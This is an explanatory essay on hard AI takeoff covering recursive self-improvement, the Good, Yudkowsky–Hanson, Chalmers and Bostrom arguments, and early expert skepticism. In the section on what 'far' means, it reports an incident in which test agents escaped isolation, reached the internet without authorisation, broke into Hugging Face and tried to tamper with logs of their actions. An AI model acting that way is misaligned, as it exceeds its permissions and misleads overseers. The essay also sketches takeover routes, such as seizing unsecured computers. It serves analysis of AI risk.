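# Hard takeoff in AI: the arguments for rapid self-improvement and the distance to dangerous capabilities

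## What a hard takeoff is, and what "far from dangerous" can mean

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A hard takeoff is too fast for governments, companies and researchers to respond while it happens. In the classic accounts, it takes hours to weeks. It is also called a fast takeoff or "FOOM", after the sound of something suddenly expanding. A gradual takeoff (also soft or slow) takes years, and AI visibly changes the world before the most powerful systems exist.

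Nobody has observed either kind. The idea goes back at least to a 1965 passage by the mathematician I. J. Good, and it remained a thought experiment for decades. The mechanism usually proposed for it, AI systems helping to build better AI systems, now partly exists. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and staff at the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic.

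### How AI systems get better

A modern AI system is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that together turn an input into an output. Developers set these numbers through training rather than by hand. They show the system data or let it attempt tasks, score the results, and have a program adjust the numbers so that later results score better. The trained network is called a model. A large training run can take three months or more.

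Developers use compute, or computing power, to train models, to test which training methods work, and to run finished models. They can get a better model by buying more compute or by using what they have more efficiently. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. The same chips can then produce a more capable model if the gain is in training, or run twice as many copies if the gain is in running the model.

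A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it solves. Scores show which of two models did better on those tasks, but they are a much poorer guide to how much better it is. The philosopher Toby Ord illustrates this with chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen along roughly a straight line. But Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds. Whether AI progress is "speeding up" therefore depends on the scale used to measure it.

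### A fast takeoff need not be a sudden one

The word "hard" combines two ideas, short duration and discontinuity. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, classified takeoffs by duration. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* gives his ranges as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. A discontinuity is a jump equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate.

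A takeoff can be fast or slow, and either kind can be continuous or discontinuous. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* makes this point and treats continuity as a matter of how surprising the progress is. If AI ability doubled in twelve weeks, then in eleven, then in ten, and so on, the takeoff would be over within a couple of years, and most of it would happen within a few months. It would still be continuous, because people could have predicted the curve in advance. If one discovery instead delivered ten years' worth of progress overnight, but systems then needed another twenty years to pull far ahead of people, the takeoff would be slow despite the sudden jump.

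The term "slow takeoff" can be confusing. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used it to predict growth that starts smoothly and ends up extremely fast. The explainer site AISafety.info uses his view as its example of a takeoff that is continuous and eventually very quick. A post on the forum LessWrong, *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, argues that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than one with a jump, because the AI at each stage helps to produce the next.

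Continuity affects whether people see the takeoff coming, and duration determines how long they have to respond once it has started.

A jump also does not require AI that improves AI. In *Hard Takeoff*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), the writer most closely associated with FOOM, ranks self-improvement as the most important route but lists several others. Human and chimpanzee brains differ rather little in gross anatomy, yet humans can do vastly more, so perhaps a few last changes to a mind's design can have disproportionately large effects. Yudkowsky called this only a light suggestion, since many small adaptations could have added up as the two species diverged.

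Another of his routes to a hard takeoff is acquiring more hardware. An AI running on a thousand processors might be improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It could then take over poorly defended computers across the internet. If 10,000 times the compute made its work only ten times as fast, those changes would take five years, even if its design had not changed first.

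A present-day version doesn't involve hacking. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to one working day. At that rate, once models reach expert level at today's running costs, the existing chips could support the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands the leading companies employ. If models reached expert level on all tasks at once, research labour would jump without any recursive self-improvement. If they reach it task by task, as seems more natural given how unevenly current systems perform, the same increase would be spread over the years that takes.

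### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements. The term covers a model that designs an entirely new successor as well as one that edits its own code. Writers differ on how much of the work AI must do, which explains some odd-looking disagreements in the press. Ord includes cases where humans still do almost everything, and by that standard the process is under way. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reserves the full term for AI that repeatedly helps build stronger successors with minimal human guidance. People still choose the research goals and check the results, so by that standard it has not arrived. According to Der Spiegel (2026), Anthropic agrees that it has not arrived in its own field, but adds that it could come before most institutions are ready.

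Whether a self-improvement loop leads to a hard takeoff depends mainly on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose a hypothetical measure of ability takes 12 months to double for the first time. After that, each doubling could take half as long as the one before, every doubling could take 12 months, or each could take 50% longer than the one before.

| Doublings completed | Ability (start = 1) | Months elapsed, each doubling takes half as long | Months elapsed, each takes 12 months | Months elapsed, each takes 1.5 times as long |
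|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
| 3 | 8 | 21 | 36 | 57 |
| 5 | 32 | 23.25 | 60 | 158 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 23.98 | 120 | 1,360 |

If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the total time in months is 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + …, which never exceeds 24, so unlimited doublings fit into two years. The tenth takes about 17 hours. If doubling times stay constant, growth is exponential and ability increases about a thousandfold in ten years. In the lengthening case, progress slows and the tenth doubling arrives after 113 years, even though AI keeps improving AI there too.

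The total time in the first result stays finite as long as each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, even if that fraction is more than half. In Chan and colleagues' illustrative calculation, which relies on uncertain historical estimates, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took 12 months, the whole series would take 50 months. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff made the halving argument about chips in 1985. If AI did the research behind faster computers, each doubling of computer speed would also double the speed of the researchers, so the next doubling would take half as long. If the first doubling took two years, the whole series would take four.

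Ord doubts that anyone working on such models believes the infinite part. Real systems run into limits of chips, data and physics. A less obvious limit is the time each round of the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. If every round needs a training run of at least three months, at most four rounds fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so ability stays finite. The vertical line requires the time per round to shrink quickly towards zero, which Ord thinks is unlikely. He finds it more plausible that a successful loop would speed up for a while, settle into a steady but much faster exponential, and then level off.

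For some writers, an intelligence explosion implies growth that becomes infinite in finite time. Chan and colleagues use a weaker definition, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on a software intelligence explosion, in which progress comes entirely from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays fixed, because developers can use a better model for research almost at once, whereas new chips and factories take years. Ord's example shows how little the weaker definition requires. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then never grew, a decade of progress would arrive every year, which would be very hard to live through even without a singularity.

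### Why speed matters for risk

AI developers today mostly fix safety problems after they appear. CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Users find one, and the developer patches the weakness in the next version. CeSIA argues that in a fast takeoff, the developer might have to fix every such weakness in advance, because the next version could already be too powerful to correct.

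Suppose that people need about six months to notice a flaw, understand it and ship a repair. A five-year takeoff then leaves time for ten repairs, and a six-month takeoff for one. A one-week takeoff leaves time for none, so any flaw present at the start remains throughout. Ord adds that larger steps between releases make this worse, because society never gets to live with the moderately powerful systems whose failures it could have survived and learned from.

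Faster AI would speed up some of the remedies too, but the balance between threat and remedy differs by field. Chan and colleagues expect that attack and defence in computer security could both move at machine speed. Biology looks less favourable to defenders. AI might design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while the vaccine has to be manufactured and given to people one at a time.

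Speed also changes how much a lead matters. If two developers follow the same curve six months apart, and ability doubles every 12 months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the rival, which is an advantage but hardly a decisive one. On the halving curve, when the leader completes its tenth doubling, it has reached about 1,000 times the starting level, while the rival has only just reached four times. The rival is still six months behind, but the leader is now about 250 times as capable. A state or company with that advantage in, say, cyber operations might be able to overpower everyone else.

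That calculation assumes the rival cannot copy, steal or buy what the leader has. Chan and colleagues note that the spread of technology could preserve a balance of power, and that even generally superhuman systems would have to wait for physical experiments and supply chains. So a fast takeoff makes a decisive lead more likely but does not guarantee it.

### Three questions inside the word "far"

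People who say that AI is "far from dangerous" may mean that a takeoff couldn't start for a long time, that it would be slow once it started, or that today's systems are far from abilities that are dangerous even without a takeoff, such as advanced cyberattack or help with weapons. These claims are largely independent. For example, a takeoff could begin in 2028 and last fifteen years, or begin in 2060 and last a month.

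An engineer who believes that automated research will stall for lack of compute might say that AI is far from a takeoff. She can point out that even Chan and colleagues, who take the prospect very seriously, judge that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, though they think newer systems are likely approaching it. But she would have to give a different answer about cyberattack. In July 2026 OpenAI was running security tests on roughly 1,200 of its internal agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer on their own. Each was supposed to work in isolation, but the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The engineer has to say that dangerous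 cyberattack capabilities are near, if not already here, and she can say so without changing her view on takeoff.

An argument about one question is therefore poor evidence about another. For example, a proof that no intelligence explosion can happen would not make any existing model safer. The relevant evidence about present abilities comes from tests. Developers now compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that they define in advance.

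A system can also be far from dangerous in ability but close in time, or the reverse. In the table's halving world, the first three doublings take 21 months, so an observer who extrapolates from that average expects the next three to take another 21. They take less than three months. In the fading world, the first three take 57 months and the next three take 192, so the same method makes future doublings seem much closer than they are. After only one doubling, an observer can't tell the worlds apart, because the first doubling takes 12 months in each.

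## The argument for an intelligence explosion, 1965 to 2014

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, made the argument in a few sentences. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

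Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better one. He expected people would then hand over all of science and technology to machines. He thought this could end in Utopia or in human extermination, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

As premises and conclusion, the argument runs:

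1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design a better machine than people can.
4. So there will be an intelligence explosion.

The last step of the argument is weak, because a machine that designs better than people do guarantees only one improved machine, and an explosion requires a long series of them in quick succession. Suppose each machine designs a successor that is twice as able and does research twice as fast. Whether progress accelerates still depends on how much harder each doubling is than the one before. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the time per doubling falls by a quarter each round and progress accelerates. If it takes three times as much work, the time per doubling rises by half each round and progress slows.

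Good's argument therefore also needs the premise that the difficulty of improving intelligence grows no faster than intelligence itself. He does not argue for this premise in his famous passage. Most of the serious debate over the next fifty years was about whether it holds, and for whom.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson, 2008

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for weeks about an intelligence explosion on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a second debate, held live in 2011.

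Like Yudkowsky, Hanson expected machines to overtake people at nearly all mental work and the economy to grow much faster as a result. But he did not accept that an intelligence explosion would happen inside a single project. His post *Foom Debate, Again* describes Yudkowsky as claiming that a cheap, unnoticed project with a weak AI on a machine in a basement could become powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world.

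Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose engineers find a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. They keep the improvements to themselves and repeat the process until the company can undercut almost every industry on Earth. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. He wrote that tools often improve one another, but that these bursts of improvement usually end quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

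The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team should use computers to build tools for building better tools. By 1968 his team could show a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart had picked the most powerful invention of the century and understood its uses long before most others did, but his group came nowhere near taking over anything. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools never seemed to make the group radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have changed this. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

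Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair test. A better text editor makes a programmer somewhat faster but doesn't change the programmer's brain. His post *Sustained Strong Recursion* illustrates the difference with a friend who buys a $10,000 bond, spends the $500 it pays each year, and thinks he is earning compound interest. After 50 years he has spent $25,000 and still owns his $10,000. If he had reinvested the payments at the same 5%, he would have about $115,000. The intelligence of an AI that improved its own design might grow even faster than compound interest, because a smarter AI could also raise the rate of growth.

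Yudkowsky didn't expect every program that works on itself to take off. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor, can compile itself and become faster. But compiling itself again produces the same compiler, so the gains stop. Yudkowsky replied to Hanson in the comments that most AIs would stall in a similar way, but his argument needed only one that didn't.

Besides recursion, Yudkowsky named four sources of sudden jumps. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* covers three. In a cascade, one change makes another possible. He guessed, for example, that our ancestors' skill at modelling other minds led to better models of themselves. A cycle is a cascade that leads back to its beginning. An insight is a piece of abstract knowledge that solves a whole class of problems at once. The sequel, *Recursion, Magic*, adds recursion and "magic", meaning discoveries a smarter mind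 would make that people cannot name beforehand.

None of this explains why one project would leave the rest of the world behind. To address this, Hanson listed what makes the best firm in an industry much better than its competitors. The gap widens if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if early wins bring resources that help with later ones. It narrows if firms can copy each other, follow shared standards or need each other's products. The earliest form of life on Earth seems to have wiped out every rival, but the pioneers of farming and industry gained much less of a lead over their neighbours. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily.

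Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added several. The most important to him was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. An AI that can rewrite itself and use the result within hours doesn't have to wait for a customer or a supplier. He also argued that the first AI to seize the internet's poorly defended computers could defend them against other AIs and keep all of that hardware for itself. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than teams of humans with tools.

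That exchange contains most of the disagreement. Feedback makes a project grow faster, but the project gains little on others if the same feedback works nearly as well for them. Yudkowsky's argument required the feedback loop inside one AI to be much tighter than the loop across the world's software industry, and in 2008 nobody had an AI on which to test this.

Hanson could cite a long economic record in support of his view. His IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, describes estimates of world output over 7,000 years. For most of that time, output doubled about every 900 years. The doubling time fell sharply over the past few centuries, and by Hanson's later account it is now about 15 years. Between 1950 and 2003, despite enormous technical change, no particular technology had much visible effect on the growth data. On this reading, new technologies sometimes change how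 fast the whole economy grows, but they do so through millions of people trading and copying, and hardly ever through a single workshop.

Hanson still forecasts rapid change. The fall in doubling time from 900 years to 15 is a sixtyfold speed-up. Another of the same size would bring the doubling time down to three months, so that the economy would grow sixteenfold in a year. Hanson's own predictions for an AI economy ranged from a month to a year per doubling. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he estimates that the transition would last roughly a decade, with another, faster growth mode perhaps following a year or two afterwards. He thought a decade was plenty of time for ordinary testing of large computer systems to catch problems with an AI's goals. On his view, takeoff would be spread across the world economy and would come with much more warning than a takeoff over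 a weekend.

Yudkowsky replied that human brains had stayed the same throughout the growth record. People used the gains from farming, science and computers to expand all three, but nobody could use them to enlarge the brain or speed up its neurons. On this view, Hanson's curves describe growth when the improver stays fixed, and an AI would change that. A commenter on *Recursion, Magic* disagreed, arguing that many important innovations had already let people alter something they previously couldn't, and that each one made it easier to improve everything else. If so, AI's ability to alter its own design would be the latest of many such innovations, and most of the earlier ones didn't produce a new growth mode.

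I think this leaves the growth record as decent evidence about tools and rather weak evidence about researchers who can redesign themselves. But Yudkowsky also needed a positive reason to expect speed, and one of the reasons he gave was not very good. In *Hard Takeoff* he argued that a gradual outcome would take a coincidence. Returns would have to diminish at just the right rate, because slightly better returns would cause an explosion and slightly worse ones stagnation. In the same post he doubted that any mathematics could predict the trajectory, given all the jumps and bottlenecks. One commenter noticed that these two claims don't fit together well, since we can't call the gradual range improbable if we can't predict the returns. World growth has also been roughly exponential for decades, so a rough balance between explosion and stagnation can clearly last.

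### Chalmers: from AI to AI+ to AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to find out exactly what an opponent would have to deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, writes "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

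1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Defeaters include disasters such as nuclear war, a lack of desire to build better AI, and active prevention. Chalmers does not count every possible obstacle as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. For example, if AI research turns out to be too hard, that is not a defeater, and the argument has failed.

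For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. If they use a method that they can easily extend, such as machine learning, then improving the learning process should produce AI above human level. If they copy a human brain, they would need some other method to go further, because a more faithful copy would not be more intelligent than the original.

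The third premise restates Good's argument and adds the assumption it lacked, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. If it holds, each generation can build a successor that is more intelligent by at least the same proportion. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes 100 times its starting level after 49 generations.

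Chalmers also shows how the thesis could fail. A 10% increase in intelligence might allow only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every generation would still be smarter than its designer, but the total gain would stay below 22% however many generations followed. The thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because smarter systems aren't necessarily better designers. Chalmers thought the thesis was the most promising place for an opponent to attack, and in 2012 he expressed mild disappointment that none of the 27 authors who had replied to his paper had concentrated on it.

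The choice of scale matters here, as it did with chess ratings. Chalmers notes that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He avoids this problem by replacing intelligence with a specific ability that increases the ability to create more of itself, such as programming. If that ability explodes, any ability closely tied to it will explode as well. Whether scientific ability or the ability to make weapons is tied to programming in this way is a separate factual question, which is easy to miss when all of these abilities are called "intelligence".

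The argument does not require a hard takeoff. Chalmers used "soon after" to mean within decades and allowed that much time for each of the last two steps, so someone could accept the argument and still expect a takeoff that takes half a century. He thought it reasonable to expect the final step within years, but only with the added premise that the new systems would run on hardware much faster than a brain.

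### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky (2013) returned to the problem in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which examines the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He asks how much additional thinking an AI gains when it uses its thinking to obtain better algorithms or more computing power, and whether it can repeat the process without the returns running out.

To show why the size of the return matters, he describes the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Such a reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron, is above 1, and dies out if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor reached a *k* of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes.

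The reaction grew so slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared with a delay, and without them *k* would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast. The return per cycle would have been the same, but each cycle would have been much shorter. Ord emphasizes the time needed for each training run for the same reason.

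Yudkowsky used the pile to distinguish three possible worlds, not as evidence about AI. One difference is that an AI, unlike a pile of uranium bricks, might work hard to get round whatever is holding it back.

In the first, which he calls an intelligence fizzle, *k* is well below 1. Many problems in computer science require exponentially more computation for each step in performance, so an AI's returns might grow only with the logarithm of its effort. A million units of work would yield a gain of 6. If the AI added that gain to the original million and tried again, the next gain would be 6.000003. In this world engineers could build an artificial John von Neumann, but millions of copies would accomplish little more than one, and human workers might well be cheaper.

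If *k* is just above 1, the result is an intelligence combustion. The world economy already looks like this, since people reinvest their discoveries and growth stays roughly exponential. One AI would add very little to the work of more than seven billion people, so progress would speed up gradually as AI labour got cheaper. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

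The third world is the intelligence explosion, with *k* far above 1 and short cycles. To support it, Yudkowsky cited human evolution, where each large gain in ability did not take ten times as much evolutionary time as the last. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". He added that AI could reinvest in its own speed, size and algorithms without first building a chip factory, and that by the time the easy improvements ran out, it might be able to design new technology.

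The three worlds start from different pieces of history, which give different answers. Yudkowsky proposed that people on every side write down their assumed returns as equations and state which historical observations would refute them. That would at least expose positions that already contradict the record. He presented this as an open problem and doubted that anyone could work out the date of an explosion this way. I find his proposal more useful than his case for a hard takeoff, because it turns a dispute about which analogy to trust into one about the size of the returns.

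### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom gave that quantity a name. Bostrom's chapter *The kinetics of an intelligence explosion*, in *Superintelligence*, starts from this equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

In Bostrom's equation, a system's rate of improvement equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom says the equation is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms.

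Bostrom counts a takeoff as complete only when the machine is vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. He describes three speeds, ranging from centuries down to minutes, which differ in what people could do before the takeoff ends. In a slow takeoff, they could negotiate treaties, train new experts and try several approaches in turn. In a moderate one, they would mostly have to rely on existing institutions and security systems. In a fast one, they would have only what they had prepared in advance. Bostrom concedes that nothing as large and quick as a moderate or fast takeoff has happened before, but he still considers both more likely than a slow one, if a takeoff happens at all.

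One reason is that recalcitrance might drop at about human level. The last missing idea might come after everything else was ready. There might be a "hardware overhang", meaning enough spare computers to run a huge number of copies of the new system. Or there might be a "content overhang". Bostrom imagines an AI that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at the speed of a computer. Within a few weeks it could master the whole Library of Congress.

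The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* asks why the system would reach human level without having already used these reserves. An AI that can read very fast would probably have read most of the internet by then, and developers would have bought any useful hardware that was cheap. The objection has held up, since developers now train language models on enormous amounts of text from the outset. An overhang is also a one-off gain, so it could cause a jump but couldn't sustain an explosion.

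Bostrom's other reason is that optimization power should rise. Success attracts money and researchers, and the AI itself gradually does more of the work. "Crossover" is his term for the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. The reading guide uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from crossover. Suppose Google makes searching 10% faster, and its own staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. For it to arrive a full 10% faster, Google's products would have to do nearly everything that its employees do.

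More attention does not reliably bring faster progress, either. The same guide looked at renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply around 1980 after the oil crisis. Technical progress hardly seemed to respond, and some measures of it were almost straight lines. One technology is limited evidence, but Bostrom offered no measurements to support the opposite view.

After the crossover, the result depends on recalcitrance. In Bostrom's worked example, outside researchers apply constant effort and double a system's ability every 18 months, which requires recalcitrance to halve whenever ability doubles. At the crossover, the AI contributes as much effort as the outside researchers. The first column of figures below uses his assumptions. The others keep his starting speed and outside effort, and vary only how recalcitrance changes.

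| Ability, relative to the crossover | Recalcitrance halves with each doubling of ability | Recalcitrance stays constant | Recalcitrance doubles with each doubling of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 months | 10.5 months | 15.4 months |
| 10 times | 15.5 months | 3.7 years | 15.8 years |
| 1,000 times | just under 18 months | 13.5 years | about 2,150 years |

In Bostrom's version, ability would become infinite at 18 months if physical limits did not prevent it. With constant recalcitrance, the system soon does almost all of the research on itself, but its progress settles at one doubling every 18 months because each doubling makes it twice as able and the next one takes twice as much work. This case is exactly at the boundary of Good's unstated premise. If recalcitrance rises at all, doublings eventually get slower. In the last column, the AI improves itself for two thousand years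 without an explosion.

The three cases look alike at the start, and the record from before the crossover wouldn't show which one is under way. A steady doubling every 18 months implies falling recalcitrance only if research effort stayed constant, as Bostrom assumed. If effort was also doubling at that rate, the same record implies constant recalcitrance, and the thousandfold increase takes 13.5 years.

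This also affects whether one project would win. Bostrom looked at six strategic technologies, including the atomic bomb, satellites and long-range missiles, and found that the runner-up trailed the leader by between one month and five years. These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff, so the leader would finish before anyone else began. A one-year takeoff could still magnify a six-month lead, as on the halving curve, but only if recalcitrance stayed low and, contrary to Hanson's objection, others couldn't copy the leader's work.

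Bostrom admitted that the shape of the recalcitrance curve was "not yet well characterized" and did not exclude a slow takeoff. The philosopher David Thorstad goes further in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), arguing that Chalmers and Bostrom both rely on scientifically implausible growth assumptions and that neither gives enough reason to accept them. "Implausible" may be too strong for the weaker kinds of explosion, which need only a limited period of acceleration, but he is right that the burden of proof is on those who predict an explosion. Good's successors showed that an explosion was consistent with everything then known, but so was self-improvement that petered out. Finding out how fast a takeoff would go requires measuring how much research effort each improvement in AI takes, and whether that amount is growing faster than the ability to supply it.

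## The claim that dangerous AI is too far off to matter, 2011 to 2017

Many AI researchers did not argue with Good's successors about the returns to self-improvement, because they thought machines capable of it were so distant that the argument could wait.

### What researchers said when asked

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a contributor to LessWrong, began emailing researchers questions about human-level AI and its risks. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reprints the email, in which Kruel said he was interviewing informally for a community blog. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, 37 experts took part and 20 of them gave a full set of dates. Their median dates were 2025 for a 10% chance of human-level AI, 2035 for a 50% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance. Most respondents found it implausible that such AI would cause human extinction.

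Kruel also asked how likely a human-level AI was to modify itself into something vastly superhuman within hours, days, or five years, and the answers varied widely.

| Researcher | 50% chance of human-level AI by | Self-modification to far superhuman level | Human extinction from badly built AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nils Nilsson | 2050 | 5% within hours, 50% within days, 90% within five years | 0.01% this century |
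| Brandon Rohrer | 2052 | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Pat Hayes | Rejected the question | Zero | Zero |
| Hector Levesque | "No idea" | "Good" | "Low" |
| Shane Legg | 2028 | "We just don't know" | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |

Nilsson, one of the founders of the field, thought a takeoff within days was as likely as not once machines could do about 80% of human jobs, but he still put the risk of extinction at one in ten thousand. Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona was quite sure that a machine able to read with understanding would become vastly more productive within days, weeks or months. He put the risk of extinction near zero "from where I sit today", and said that such a machine was still well beyond anyone's grasp. Cohen accepted much of the case for a fast takeoff, and was reassured mostly by how far off he thought such a machine was.

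Kruel chose his sample loosely, writing to well-cited researchers, people listed on Wikipedia and anyone his readers suggested. AI Impacts classes 10 of the 27 people with usable predictions as researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the whole range of human mental work. They presumably chose that field because they thought AGI was achievable. Other respondents refused to guess, and one wrote that his firmest belief about the date was that nobody could usefully estimate it.

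By 2015 Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had made the subject front-page news. The most quoted response from a working engineer came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said either might become a pressing problem in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, but he didn't know how to work on it productively now, and he was more worried about jobs. Ng used the comparison again at a conference in March 2016 (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

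Later that year Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a group of senior researchers. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when they thought we would achieve it. Of 193 fellows, 80 replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni added the last two groups and wrote in MIT Technology Review that over 92% of respondents placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. The article's headline was that the experts did not consider superintelligence a threat.

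The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had not asked anyone about threats. Vincent Müller and Bostrom had asked about outcomes in an earlier survey, and more than half of their respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. Dafoe and Russell also objected to treating "more than 25 years" as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". They were right on both points. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and feared it would have given the same answer as one who expected it in 2500. Even the 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023 by Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues, who gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, would be counted in Etzioni's 92% if they had given that date in his survey.

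In 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, made the fullest sceptical case in an essay on seven mistakes people make when predicting AI. One mistake is to extend an exponential curve without asking what drives it. The storage on a $400 iPod grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but growth stopped because customers had no use for that much storage. Another mistake is to imagine a technology so far in the future that its limits are unknown, so nobody can refute any claim about it. Brooks also thought people greatly underestimate how long new machines take to spread through the economy.

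### The claim in four steps

Put together, these statements make an argument that few of the researchers set out in full:

1. Current methods lack something that dangerous AI would need.
2. Supplying it will take decades.
3. There will be clear warning before dangerous AI arrives.
4. So work on the danger now is wasted.

Someone can accept the first of these and reject the others. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told Kruel that researchers did not yet agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, but he still called AI his number one risk for the century.

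### What current methods lacked

Ng used machine translation to argue that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Baidu and its rivals had trained systems on practically all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but the systems still translated much worse than people. Ng concluded that humans must learn very differently. In a written answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he described the AI of the day as still very limited.

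Brooks gave a similar example of a program that could label a photograph as people playing frisbee in a park. When a person describes a photograph that way, listeners assume the person also knows what shape a frisbee is and whether you can eat one. The program could not answer either question, so its performance at labelling was a bad guide to its general competence.

Both observations were correct when they made them. The gap Ng described has never really closed, as language models still read far more text than any human does, but translation improved. In 2018, three years after his interview, Microsoft researchers reported that their system matched professional translators on a set of Chinese news sentences. Other researchers disputed this, since judges preferred the human versions when they saw whole documents, but the systems were no longer "far worse". Current chatbots also answer questions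 about frisbees without difficulty. Engineers made these improvements with new network designs and much more data and compute, without finding out how people learn from so little data.

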